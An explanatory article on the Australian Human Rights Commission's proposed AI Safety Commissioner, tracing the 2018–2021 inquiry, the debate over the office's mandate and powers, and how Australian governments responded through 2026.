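# The Australian Human Rights Commission's Proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner

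## How the Commission's inquiry led to the proposal

The AI Safety Commissioner is a proposed public office that the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission), Australia's national human rights institution, recommended to the federal government in 2021. The Commission wanted an independent statutory office, which an Act of Parliament would create and protect from ministerial direction. The office would build up the expertise of existing regulators, monitor the use of artificial intelligence (AI), advise policy makers and issue guidance. As of December 2026, no government has created it. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced a different body, an AI safety regulator to enforce rules on the companies that develop the most advanced models.

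The proposal came out of an inquiry that ran from July 2018 to March 2021. The Commission had been asking about a new body since its first consultation paper, and the idea changed a good deal before *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) set out the final version. In January 2019 the body had a different name and was meant to promote innovation as well as human rights, and the Commission was considering whether it should be able to fine companies. By December 2019 the Commission had dropped the name, the innovation role and the idea of fines.

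### The Commission and Edward Santow

The Commission dates from 1986 and works under its own Act. The government funds it but does not direct it. In a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, the Australian Human Rights Commission (2018) described its work as education, policy development and conciliating complaints under federal human rights and anti-discrimination law. It can also inquire into a human rights issue and recommend changes, but it cannot legislate or oblige a government to do so. The Final Report therefore gave the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, recommendations that ministers did not have to adopt.

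Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow led the inquiry and co-wrote its main documents. His post already exists at the Commission and is separate from the proposed AI Safety Commissioner. Four partner organisations contributed expertise and some of the resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal information company LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. The Commission took sole responsibility for the content. Two of the partners also supported a new body, as described below.

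### Decisions made with AI

The inquiry covered AI in decision making and access to digital technology for people with disability, and the proposal belongs to the first subject. The Commission confined itself to what it called AI-informed decision making. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020) defines this as making a decision that has a "legal, or similarly significant, effect" on someone, where AI played a material part in reaching it. The quoted phrase comes from the European Union's data protection law. The definition covers a bank's refusal of a home loan, for example, but not a film recommendation.

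The Final Report's examples include lending and facial recognition. Banks have always judged whether applicants are creditworthy, but they increasingly use AI to do it, so a financial regulator has to apply old rules to decisions made in a new way. On facial recognition, Farthing and colleagues noted that some systems have high error rates, especially for certain racial groups, and that a mistaken identification matters far more when the police act on it.

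The Australian Human Rights Commission worried that people might be unable to find out when a computer system had made a bad decision. It argued in 2018 that if nobody can see how a system reached its result, it can be impossible to tell whether race or some other forbidden consideration played a part, and an affected person has little to challenge.

The Australian background to the inquiry was "robodebt", the automated debt recovery system that the welfare agency Centrelink launched in July 2016. It compared the income people had declared to Centrelink with their tax records and calculated debts using broad assumptions about annual salary. Compliance interventions rose from about 20,000 in 2015–16 to about 783,000 in 2016–17. The Commission used the term "AI" loosely, for a cluster of techniques that includes some forms of automation, so the term could cover a system as unsophisticated as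 robodebt.

### From the issues paper to the Final Report

Santow launched the inquiry on 24 July 2018 at a Sydney conference with about 450 attendees, according to *Technology and Human Rights*, a notice from CFNHRI, a network of Commonwealth human rights institutions. The Australian Human Rights Commission released an issues paper the same day, made up mostly of questions. The idea of a body was there from the start, as one question, reproduced in *Human rights and technology*, a submission to the inquiry, was whether decisions of this kind called for an organisation with a leading part in "promoting responsible innovation". The Commission received 118 submissions, 14 of them confidential. The University of Technology Sydney recommended a "Technology Assessment Office" in its submission, which would do research, work with government bodies and educate the public.

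In January 2019 the Commission added a step that its original timetable had not included. With the World Economic Forum, the international organisation best known for its Davos meetings, it published a white paper on this one question. Davis, Farthing and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the possible body a "Responsible Innovation Organisation" and said that a new or an existing organisation could take the role. They were careful to endorse no particular design. Still, the menu of powers they offered for comment was long, and some of the items were strong:

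- compelling companies to hand over information and documents, as the competition regulator can
- setting standards or codes, with fines for breaches
- certifying AI products that respect human rights
- hearing complaints from people harmed by AI-informed decisions, and ordering remedies

Softer functions filled out the menu, such as advising government and collecting examples of good practice.

The Commission held a symposium on the white paper on 6 March 2019, two days before submissions closed, and received 63 submissions, seven of them confidential. One submission came late, in June, from the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OAIC welcomed the white paper as a chance to consider how AI might affect human rights, including privacy.

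The discussion paper followed in December 2019, with 29 proposals. Proposal 19 was for an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would focus on preventing harm and protecting human rights. It would build the capacity of existing regulators, monitor the use of AI and provide policy expertise. The proposal did not include fines, certification or a complaints function, and it did not mention innovation. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's accompanying media release, *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), Santow spoke of technology "being 'beta tested' on vulnerable members of our community". The OAIC told the Commission in response to the discussion paper that regulators needed technical expertise to enforce the law, and that a new body could be a central source of it.

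This round brought 108 submissions, ten of them confidential, bringing the total over three rounds to 289, though many organisations wrote in more than once. The Commission also held roundtables and interviewed experts. It had planned to finish by early 2020, but Santow signed off the Final Report on 1 March 2021, after a last phase conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Attorney-General tabled it in Parliament that May. Two of its 38 recommendations, numbers 22 and 23, set out the functions and structure of the AI Safety Commissioner. By then the main reason for having a commissioner was quite clear. Santow said in Cosmos' *What do we want human rights around AI* that the pace of change was so fast that "we do need to make sure that our regulators are keeping up".

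Farthing and colleagues wrote that stakeholders "strongly supported" an independent statutory authority. Their footnote cites 13 of the 108 submissions to the discussion paper and five to the issues paper. The supporters include LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney, both partners in the project. The small number of citations only partly weakens the claim, because the inquiry also covered television captioning and broadband prices, and many submitters had no reason to discuss a new AI body. The footnote is evidence of support among those who addressed the question, but it doesn't measure opinion across all the submissions.

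### Should the same body promote innovation?

In its annual report for 2020–21, the Australian Human Rights Commission described its recommendations as "consensus-driven". However, the submitters who wanted a new body disagreed about whether its mandate should include promoting AI innovation as well as protecting people from AI.

The white paper had leaned towards combining protection and promotion, which on its reasoning were largely the same work. Davis and colleagues thought the business case for the organisation would probably rest on its ability to speed up the adoption of AI. They reported that only 9 per cent of Australia's listed companies were making sustained investments in AI, against 20 per cent in the United States. An organisation that helped companies spot unfair bias early would save them from failed launches and compensation claims. It could also set a common benchmark that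 gave firms some reward for automating fairly, perhaps in export markets too.

The UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* proposed a body that would advise on gaps in governance and also strengthen Britain's position as a trusted place for data-driven businesses to invest. Some Australian submitters took a similar view. *Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum Project Submission*, a response to the white paper by Walter, Kemka and colleagues, a group of AI practitioners, listed innovation first among the goals of AI regulation and minimising harm near the end. According to Farthing and colleagues, a number of government and private sector organisations saw nothing unusual in one public body promoting both innovation and human rights. They cite the symposium and submissions from the consulting firm KPMG Australia and the University of Technology Sydney,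 so any government agency that held this view presumably expressed it at the symposium.

Lindsay, Clarke and Greenleaf (2019), three specialists in technology law and policy, argued against the proposed "Responsible Innovation Organisation" in *Does AI Need Governance?*, calling its name a "completely inappropriate title". They accepted that a government can legitimately both regulate an industry and stimulate it, but argued that the same organisation must never do both, because its interests would conflict. A role in promoting industry, they thought, would inevitably dominate the body and distort its views. They also objected to joint funding by industry because it risked regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to watch. They wanted instead a small, publicly funded body with a limited lifespan, staffed by people who understood AI. Australia,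 they wrote, had no policy organisation with permanent AI expertise, and certainly none free of industry-development goals.

The Final Report also lists Julia Powles, Marco Rizzi, Fiona McGaughey and David Glance, who made another submission on the white paper, among those who saw an inherent conflict or tension between the two aims. Yet Rizzi and Glance had earlier made a submission on the issues paper that the Commission counted as support for a new institution. The *Hub Submission* (2019), from the Allens Hub, a research centre on technology law, likewise stressed the need to keep the focus on human rights and on the risks that AI poses to individuals.

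The Commonwealth Bank was among those who urged that the body focus on human rights, so opinion did not divide neatly between business and civil society. KPMG Australia and the University of Technology Sydney urged the same focus, and their submissions also said that protecting rights and supporting innovation were compatible. They seem to have thought that the body should put rights first but could still do something for innovation.

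### The Commission's choice and its reasons

The Commission sided with the critics of a joint mandate. It decided that the AI Safety Commissioner should focus mainly on human rights, with special attention to the groups at greatest risk, and should not actively promote the economic benefits of AI. Farthing and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first was that using AI to make important decisions carries real risks to people's rights. The second was that innovation already has many supporters, since companies have a commercial interest in it, while far fewer bodies protect safety and rights. The government could pursue innovation through the national digital strategy it was then writing.

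The second reason is the better argument for the narrow mandate, and the white paper had supplied some evidence for it without meaning to. Davis and colleagues recorded that the 2018–19 federal budget gave $29.9 million over four years to strengthen Australia's capability in AI. So promotion had public money behind it as well as private money. A new office that joined in would add little, and it would risk exactly the distortion that Lindsay and colleagues described. Their warning applies to an adviser as much as to an enforcer, because an office that lives by its advice has little to offer once people suspect that it is selling something. (Their "inevitably" is probably too strong. The OAIC, which had every reason to care about independence, told the Commission that the British centre was a model with merit.)

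One drawback is that an office accountable only for harm has no particular reason to notice when its caution keeps a useful system out of a hospital. The Commission would presumably reply that others will notice and object loudly. Its proposal also gave some attention to benefits, since the office's advice to policy makers was supposed to help with "taking opportunities" as well as addressing risks.

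The Commission also claimed that a regulatory framework that protects human rights is more likely to foster responsible innovation than to stifle it. It reasoned that rules that deal with the risks create a stable environment, which encourages investment, and give the public grounds to trust the technology. This view is common, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, also advises campaigners to explain that human rights "do not stymie innovation". Both organisations assert the claim without demonstrating it. The Final Report has no footnote for it, and the nearest thing to evidence in the inquiry's papers is robodebt. Davis and colleagues cited robodebt as a system whose designers put efficiency first, and which led to unjust outcomes, lost trust and the expense of intervening afterwards. That is a good reason to think that careless automation can be expensive, but it does not show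 whether rules against it leave a country with more innovation overall.

The claim also depends heavily on what "responsible" means. If responsible innovation means innovation that respects human rights, then rules protecting human rights will favour it more or less by definition. The claim is interesting only if it covers innovation in general, and the Final Report contains evidence against that broader version. Farthing and colleagues recommended a moratorium on facial recognition in high-risk decisions, and a ban on companies making decisions with AI that nobody can explain. Those may well be good policies, but each would stop somebody from selling or using a product. They also noted, with apparent approval, that Germany's national AI strategy acknowledges a tension between protecting rights and pursuing investment and growth.

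The choice of mandate would still make sense even if protecting people from bad AI-informed decisions meant somewhat less innovation in Australia. Companies and government departments were already pushing for innovation, and hardly anyone with technical expertise had the job of protecting the people affected by those decisions.

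## What the AI Safety Commissioner would do and how it would be set up

The Commission wanted the AI Safety Commissioner to work mainly by helping others make better decisions. Under Recommendation 22, it would train regulators, monitor AI, advise policy makers and issue guidance. Regulators, ministers and banks would still make the decisions that affect the public, such as those on loan applications and complaints.

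### Helping regulators: the example of bank lending

Farthing and colleagues said the office's primary role would be to help existing regulators. Its staff would train each regulator in how organisations use AI in its field. They would also teach the typical "lifecycle" of an AI system, from the first business case and the choice of data to testing and later monitoring, so that regulators could work out where problems were most likely to arise.

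The inquiry's main example was bank lending. Suppose a bank automates its home loan decisions with a system trained on years of decisions by loan officers who were prejudiced against women. The system can learn to keep turning women down, even if its designers had no such prejudice. Federal law already forbids a business to refuse someone a service because of her sex, however it makes the decision, so the law on lending does not need to change. But the evidence of discrimination is in the training data rather than in any current employee's conduct, so an investigator has to know to ask for the data and how to test it.

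Other cases are harder to spot. A system with no information about applicants' ethnic origin can still disadvantage one group if it relies on postcodes and many people in that group live in the same suburb. Under Australian law, this is indirect discrimination if the rule is unreasonable and applies to everyone but disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic.

Regulators already had strong investigative powers. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, could compel a bank to produce documents, and the competition and privacy regulators had similar powers. The Human Rights Commission worried that a company might say its system was too opaque to provide the information. Recommendation 13 therefore proposed a law requiring the company to comply anyway and allowing a regulator or court to draw an adverse inference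 if it didn't. ASIC would still need someone who could interpret the documents, and the AI Safety Commissioner was meant to provide that expertise.

It is less certain how badly regulators needed the help. Farthing and colleagues wrote that regulators "generally recognised" the need for more capacity, but the two they cited by name are both information and privacy regulators, the federal OAIC and its counterpart in the state of Victoria. They also cited a consultation roundtable, where other regulators may have agreed. The lending example is plausible, but it seems to be the Commission's own rather than a complaint from ASIC.

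### Monitoring, advice and guidance

The office would also monitor how organisations in Australia and overseas develop and use AI in decision making, especially where human rights are most at risk, and report its findings. It could examine a single worrying case or track a trend across the economy. Regulators and ministers would get early notice of changes they might have to deal with. Monitoring would be difficult because much of the research happens inside companies that strictly limit what they disclose. Farthing and colleagues expected public sources and industry cooperation to supply most of what the office needed.

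The Commissioner would advise ministers, officials and Parliament on policy. Someone drafting a law on automated decisions could ask the office how human rights law applies, whether a voluntary standard would be enough, or how the science was developing. The office would collect views from academics, industry and civil society, including groups that governments rarely consult on AI. Some submitters also hoped it would improve coordination between agencies, and KPMG Australia suggested that it help develop an AI curriculum for government officials.

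The commissioner would give guidance to agencies and companies that wanted to obey the law but were unsure how. For example, an agency that must give people reasons for its decisions could learn how to do so when AI had played a part, and how to supply a technical explanation as well. SAS Institute Australia, an analytics software company, said that the technology community wanted a "translation" of its legal obligations.

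The Commission cited, as an example of such guidance, a technical paper on algorithmic bias that it had published in November 2020 with four research and consumer organisations. This example somewhat weakens the case for a new office, since the Commission produced the paper without one. Recommendation 18 also asked the government to fund the Commission, not the AI Safety Commissioner, to write guidelines on anti-discrimination law and AI. The case for the office is much stronger on training regulators, because no existing body had that job.

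### Seven tasks from the rest of the Final Report

Farthing and colleagues also listed seven jobs for the office, drawn from their earlier chapters on AI. Two concern human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a new system would affect people's rights. The Commission wanted the assessments to be compulsory for federal agencies before they used AI to make administrative decisions, and voluntary for companies.

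| Recommendation | Task | Who would do it, in the wording of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Audit all current and proposed AI-informed decision making by or for government agencies | The AI Safety Commissioner or another suitable expert body |
| 7 | Write guidance on giving reasons, including a technical explanation, for AI-informed decisions | A suitable expert body, such as the AI Safety Commissioner |
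| 9 | Write guidance for the private sector on human rights impact assessments | The AI Safety Commissioner |
| 14 | Lead a taskforce on building human rights into AI systems, which would also advise on standards and supervised trials | An independent body, such as the AI Safety Commissioner |
| 15 | Develop a tool to help companies carry out impact assessments | An independent body, such as the AI Safety Commissioner |
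| 16 | Review the rules for government purchases of AI decision-making tools | The Department of Finance, in consultation with others |
| 17 | Write guidance for the private sector on human review and monitoring of AI systems | An expert body, such as the AI Safety Commissioner |

The audit was probably the most valuable of these. According to Farthing and colleagues, the public knew little about how the Australian Government used AI or assessed its risks, whereas New Zealand's government had published a report on its own algorithms in 2018. The Australian audit would be public, and it would name the tools in use and describe how agencies had tested them. It would also cover government-owned businesses and private bodies that make decisions on the government's behalf. Some submitters objected that this would be a major undertaking, and Microsoft thought the effort should go into building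 skills across government instead. But the two aren't really alternatives, because it is hard to train people to oversee systems that nobody has listed.

Only Recommendation 9 depends on the AI Safety Commissioner existing. A government could give five of the other tasks to another expert body. Recommendation 16, which covers the procurement review, doesn't mention the office, although the Commission lists that review among the office's tasks. This flexibility made the individual recommendations easier to adopt, but it also made it easier to do without the office.

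### Why the Commission did not want an AI regulator

The Commission was firm that the office should support regulators and not become one. It reasoned from the view that the law should regulate the use of AI and generally not the technology itself. Farthing and colleagues pointed out that AI has almost limitless uses, so it would be very difficult to find general legal principles to fit them all. The term "AI" also has no precise technical meaning, so a law built on it would be hard to draft clearly enough for people to follow. They added that what matters to people is mostly how somebody uses a technology, so a law that requires one technique for a task can hinder innovation unnecessarily.

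The Commission preferred laws that require an outcome, such as a procedurally fair decision, and leave the decision maker to work out how to achieve it. Many such laws already exist, and it thought the first step was to apply them more effectively. It made exceptions for uses, such as facial recognition in policing, that it considered risky enough to human rights to need direct regulation.

On this view, existing regulators should enforce the law when AI is involved. For example, the body that enforces lending law should also deal with loan decisions made with AI. The Digital Industry Group, whose members include Google and Facebook, similarly argued that most problems with AI come from how it is used in particular sectors.

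This is a good argument against writing a law around particular techniques, but a weaker one against a single regulator, because one body could in principle enforce rules about many different uses. The OAIC already enforces privacy law across very different industries. A better argument against a single regulator is that ASIC would still supervise banks, so a lender would answer to two bodies for the same decision, and the newer one would know less about lending. The drawback of relying on existing regulators is that some harmful uses of AI may fall outside all their remits. Presumably the AI Safety Commissioner would notice such a gap and advise Parliament to fill it, but that could take years.

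Farthing and colleagues reported "general agreement" that no single body should regulate all uses of AI. They cited three submissions, from the Commonwealth Bank, the digital rights organisation Access Now and an individual, R Chalmers. Three is a small number to support a claim of general agreement, though the fact that a bank and a digital rights group agreed is some evidence for it.

### The power to investigate

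The office would have one significant power of its own, to investigate or audit the development and use of AI, including algorithms, to identify and reduce effects on human rights. Farthing and colleagues recommended that it have this power "in some circumstances" and expected it to use the power only sparingly. They cited as a precedent the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, which they said already had such a power.

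The Australian Human Rights Commission left most details of the audit power open. It did not specify whether a complaint, a regulator's request or the office's own suspicion would trigger an audit. It also did not say whether a company would have to let the auditors in, or what the penalty would be for obstructing them. A footnote cites ASIC's compulsory information-gathering powers, so the Commission may well have had similar powers in mind. But Recommendation 22 covers only the investigation of "developments and trends", which sounds more like research, and the power to audit appears only in the discussion that follows. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the short version that a busy minister was more likely to read, mentions the audit of government agencies' AI but no general power to audit companies.

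The most important missing detail is whether the commissioner could compel companies to submit to audits. Without that power, the office could audit only companies that agreed, and a company that suspects its system discriminates has a strong reason to refuse.

Submitters disagreed about how far the office's powers should go. The New South Wales (NSW) Bar Association, which represents barristers, suggested that a statutory office should possibly have enforcement powers. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted the office to audit systems for bias and have legal authority to impose a ban or a fine. The Digital Industry Group was wary of creating any new AI regulator and objected to the office examining how algorithms work in detail. It feared that such monitoring could lead to the publication of commercially sensitive information, and that companies would then invest less in Australian AI,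 leaving Australians with fewer and worse products.

The Commission proposed that the office could conduct audits but not impose bans or fines. This has some merit, because a company is more likely to ask for advice from an office that cannot punish it. However, the competition and privacy regulators both publish guidance and enforce the law, so one office can do both. If the office found a discriminatory lending system, it could presumably refer the matter to a regulator that could impose penalties. The Council for Civil Liberties would have a stronger case where no such regulator existed, because the office could do little more than describe the problem publicly.

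The Digital Industry Group's concern about secrets looks easier to address than its concern about investment. Regulators already compel companies to hand over sensitive documents, and a duty of confidentiality could prevent most of the harm. The Law Council of Australia suggested a "public interest steward" as an alternative or addition to public disclosure in the inquiry's separate discussion of how companies should explain their decisions. Something similar might have worked for audits, but the Commission did not propose it. Farthing and colleagues reported the claim about investment without offering evidence for or against it.

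### Independence, funding and the advisory council

Under Recommendation 23, the office would be independent of government in its structure, operations and legislative mandate. The Australian Government would provide all or most of its funding. The office would be required to "have regard to" the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people, meaning it must consider those effects but can reach its own conclusions. It would draw on expertise in fields including engineering, law, ethics and social science.

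Part of that expertise would come from an AI advisory council. Farthing and colleagues suggested senior representatives from the competition, privacy and online safety regulators, the Commission itself, the industry department and the national science agency CSIRO, along with the Chief Scientist, the Australian Statistician and a few others. All of them are public officials or come from public bodies. Such a council could help agencies coordinate, which was one of its purposes, but it is a poor way to hear from people affected by a system like robodebt, even though Farthing and colleagues called civil society input a "strong theme" of the consultation. The list was only a suggestion, so a government could have added to it.

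The Commission saw public funding as a way to secure independence and public trust. It asked for "adequate" resources but gave no figure. It would have allowed some income from industry or the community, with protections against conflicts of interest. Responsible Technology Australia, an advocacy group, suggested an industry levy as another way to secure independence. A levy could protect the office from a government that wanted to cut its budget, and if it were compulsory, companies could not threaten to withdraw their money. That would partly answer the objection Lindsay and colleagues had made to joint funding by industry. The Commission reported the levy proposal but did not adopt it.

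### A separate body or part of an existing one

The Commission described itself as "agnostic" about where the office should sit, provided that it was independent. It offered two Australian models, as they stood in 2021. The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online safety, had a standalone office under a 2015 Act. The National Children's Commissioner worked inside the Commission, carried out functions on its behalf and had formal access to its expertise.

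The difference between the two models was small, because even the standalone eSafety Commissioner relied on an existing agency, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, which employed all of its staff. But the Children's Commissioner had no separate institution, and so had less freedom to disagree with colleagues. That freedom could matter for an office meant to advise regulators in many fields. If the AI Safety Commissioner were part of ASIC, for example, a privacy or police oversight body might reasonably wonder whether its problems would come second to those of the banks.

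However, the Australian Academy of Science and the Consumer Policy Research Centre, among others, urged that the new body collaborate with existing regulators and not duplicate their work. The Commonwealth Bank and R Chalmers wanted to put it inside an existing body. Submitters suggested the privacy, competition and financial regulators, as well as the Commission itself, as possible hosts. Since the Commission was a candidate, it was probably wise not to choose. It recommended that the Attorney-General's Department consult openly on the question.

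### What became of the British model

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023), a later submission on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, argued that every country would benefit from an independent statutory body of this kind. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the OAIC had singled out as a foreign model with merit, was about to become less independent.

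In February 2024 the British government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to the official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), the new name more accurately reflected its mission. By then it was a directorate supporting the science and technology department's efforts to drive innovation and economic growth. The new name dropped the word "ethics", which Lindsay and colleagues could fairly have cited in support of their warning that promotion would come to dominate a body with a mixed mandate.

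The renamed unit lasted less than a year. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced in January 2025 that the unit's teams were moving to three other parts of the department. The Government Digital Service took over its work on the responsible use of AI in the public sector. A new AI Opportunities Unit took over its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems perform as they should. Its researchers on public attitudes joined a team working on digital inclusion. Murray (2025), a minister, confirmed these moves that October in *Innovation*, a written answer to a parliamentary question.

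The British government then announced on 22 July 2026 that it would divide the department's own functions among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The announcement did not mention the old centre's teams, but they have probably ended up in at least two departments.

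Some of the centre's work survived these moves, and its staff may be doing it as well as ever. But British regulators no longer have one place to go for the help that the OAIC had in mind. The centre's last years support the Commission's insistence on a statutory office, because ministers could rename and break up a directorate just by announcing it. An Australian government would have to go back to Parliament to abolish an office with its own Act. It could still cut the office's budget, though, because Recommendation 23 left all or most of the funding under the government's control.

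## What governments did with the proposal, 2021 to early 2026

The Final Report went to the government of Scott Morrison, and no formal response from that government or the next has come to light. Nearly two years after the report reached Parliament, the trade publication Biometric Update wrote in *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* that the report had "yet to receive a government response". Ministers may have considered the AI Safety Commissioner without announcing a view, or moved on to other things, so the lack of a response doesn't mean that they rejected the idea.

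### The Morrison government's own plans

In June 2021, a month after the Final Report was tabled, the government published the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), which promised in a single sentence to consider the report. Christian Porter, who had been Attorney-General when Santow signed off the report, wrote the plan's foreword as industry minister. He wanted many of the plan's initiatives to have "increasing commercialisation as a central principle".

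The plan did create a new AI body, the National AI Centre, inside the science agency CSIRO. Its job was to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and help smaller businesses adopt the technology. The centre was part of a $124.1 million package that also paid for scholarships and regional grants. It was a new, publicly funded supporter of innovation, which Farthing and colleagues had argued already had plenty of supporters. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources relied mainly on eight voluntary ethics principles from 2019 and on reviews of existing law, such as the Privacy Act, to protect against harm.

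In March 2022, a taskforce in the prime minister's department consulted on AI and automated decisions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022) described the proposed AI Safety Commissioner accurately in a list of earlier work, but took no position on it. The paper said people sometimes saw Australian regulators as "lagging behind industry", which was the problem the office was meant to solve, yet none of its ten consultation questions was about a new body. Five were about removing obstacles to AI or speeding up its adoption, and only one was about whether the risks required new regulation or guidance.

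The taskforce planned to follow up with possible reforms later that year. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet closed the consultation on 20 May 2022, the day before the election that brought Anthony Albanese's Labor government to power. In July, the department's digital economy work moved to the industry department, which published its own discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023.

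### Two requests to the new government

The Commission responded to the discussion paper that July with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The industry department had asked for non-regulatory ideas, and the Commission proposed the AI Safety Commissioner in section 5. It described the office's four functions almost word for word as it had in 2021. It added that the office's guidance to companies should draw on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It also asked the government to give existing regulators more money and expertise until the office was ready. This request was sensible, but it gave ministers another alternative to creating the office.

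The larger change was in the law that the Commission wanted alongside the office. In 2021 it had generally preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Now it also wanted an AI Act, with the European Union's as one example, to cover harms that other laws missed. A government body would oversee the Act, but the Commission did not specify whether this would be the AI Safety Commissioner. Overseeing it would have made the office more like a regulator.

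Santow had by then left the Commission for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), which he co-directs. In August, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) asked for an "AI Commissioner" in *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’*. Its function would be "almost identical" to that of the office proposed in 2021. They acknowledged that two of them had been responsible for the original recommendation.

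The 2023 version differed from the Final Report's proposal in some ways. Its AI Commissioner would also draw together policy from federal and state departments. The commissioner would look out for new risks, but the 2023 version did not list a power to investigate. The government's wider AI strategy would guide the office's remit, and the proposed aim of that strategy was to "encourage innovation for public benefit" while upholding human rights. The Final Report had deliberately kept the promotion of AI's economic benefits out of the office's mandate. The 2023 version did not make the commissioner a promoter of AI, but it made the mandate less clear.

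The three thought that the case for the office had "only strengthened" since 2021. They cited surveys in which only about a third of Australians were willing to trust AI systems, and their institute's finding that most corporate leaders lacked the knowledge to govern AI well. This is decent evidence that companies needed guidance, but weaker evidence that regulators needed help. Two of the submission's own examples suggest that regulators could manage without an AI Commissioner. The competition regulator won a case against the hotel booking site Trivago, whose algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it, and a court ordered penalties of $44.7 million. The privacy regulator found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had broken the law by collecting Australians' images without consent. But neither case required finding discrimination hidden in training data, as in the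 Commission's lending example, and a smaller regulator might have struggled with either.

### After robodebt

The government came closest to accepting such an office when it responded to the Royal Commission into robodebt, which reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, recommended that the government consider a new or expanded body to audit automated decision making, including for fairness and bias. The Human Rights Commission had wanted its new office to carry out a similar audit of government AI, although Holmes had a permanent function in mind. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendation and appointed Santow to a board advising on changes to the welfare system.

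Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to very little. In April 2026 the Attorney-General's Department was still developing a legal framework for automated decisions in government services. In describing that work, the government mentioned safeguards and transparency requirements, but not an auditing body.

### Mandatory guardrails and a possible regulator

In January 2024 the government gave its interim response to the 2023 consultation. Industry minister Ed Husic announced in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the government was considering mandatory guardrails (binding duties) for AI in high-risk settings. iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that the government would set up an expert advisory group to help develop the guardrails. Because the group was temporary, it could hardly do the long-term work of an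 AI Safety Commissioner.

In UTS's *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, Santow's institute nevertheless welcomed the response for recognising that existing laws were inadequate. In September 2024, the Australian Government published *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a consultation paper that proposed ten guardrails. The paper said the government's consultations had shown that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses".

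The guardrails would require developers and users of high-risk AI to take preventive steps throughout a system's life. According to a summary by the Tech Council of Australia, the government offered three ways to introduce them: building them into existing regulatory frameworks, passing framework legislation, or passing an AI Act. The paper also raised the possibility of an independent AI regulator to monitor and enforce the rules. This was the first time in the proposal's history that the government had consulted on a permanent, independent AI body, but the body was a regulator rather than the proposed commissioner, and the government had not yet decided to create it.

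The Human Technology Institute (2024) argued in October that the legislation should deal with enforcement, and discussed both action by regulators and a new right to sue. The Australian Human Rights Commission replied the same day with *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). The Commission backed an AI Act and complained that most of its 38 recommendations from 2021 had not been implemented.

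Section 5.2 of the Commission's submission called the office an "AI Commissioner". The new title does not seem to matter much, because the Commission's news item *Australia needs AI regulation* used both names for the same proposal. The Commission welcomed the idea of a regulator but thought that monitoring and enforcement were not enough, because businesses, agencies and the public were adopting AI without understanding its risks or the rules that might be coming. It asked again for an office that would advise people on the law and train existing regulators, and it added public education to the office's functions.

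It also wrote that an AI Commissioner could have a "meaningful and expansive role" in law reform, enforcement and community engagement. Yet it formally recommended an AI Commissioner "as proposed" in the Final Report, which had left enforcement to existing regulators. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the Commission expected the government to create a regulator and wanted to attach its own functions to it. That would have been a reasonable tactic, since a government willing to fund one new AI body was unlikely to fund two.

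### The return to existing law

The government did not create either office. On 2 December 2025 it released its National AI Plan, which dropped the move towards mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators. The government also planned to set up an AI Safety Institute to support them.

*Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on harms, gives the Australian Government's reasons. Most Australian law applies whatever technology a company uses, so much of it already covers AI. For instance, a Treasury review had found that consumers had the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones. Regulators know their own sectors and are best placed to judge what AI is doing there. The government also considered this approach flexible because it could pass targeted laws against particular harms as they appeared, and it promised to intervene further if necessary.

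Much of this resembles the Commission's own case against a single AI regulator. But the Commission also thought that regulators needed expert help and that some of the laws needed changing. The plan's critics concentrated on the laws. The University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* argued that the government's reliance on existing law would be more credible if it had a plan for its backlog of reforms, including those on privacy, consumer protection and automated government decisions. In UTS's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), Santow said that Australia's failure to modernise its laws was "causing real harm" through AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and abuse, and that the government should carry out the reforms it had already promised.

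The government had made some progress in 2024. It had clarified that the crime of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made with AI, and it had passed a first set of privacy reforms. From 10 December 2026, those reforms require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests.

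The critics were nevertheless right about the backlog. In 2023, iTnews reported that the government had agreed to draft a right for people to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. The Australian Government (2026) was still "considering this proposal" when it responded to a Senate committee's report on AI in April 2026. In the meantime, a person denied a loan by an automated system could not rely on this right because it had not become law.

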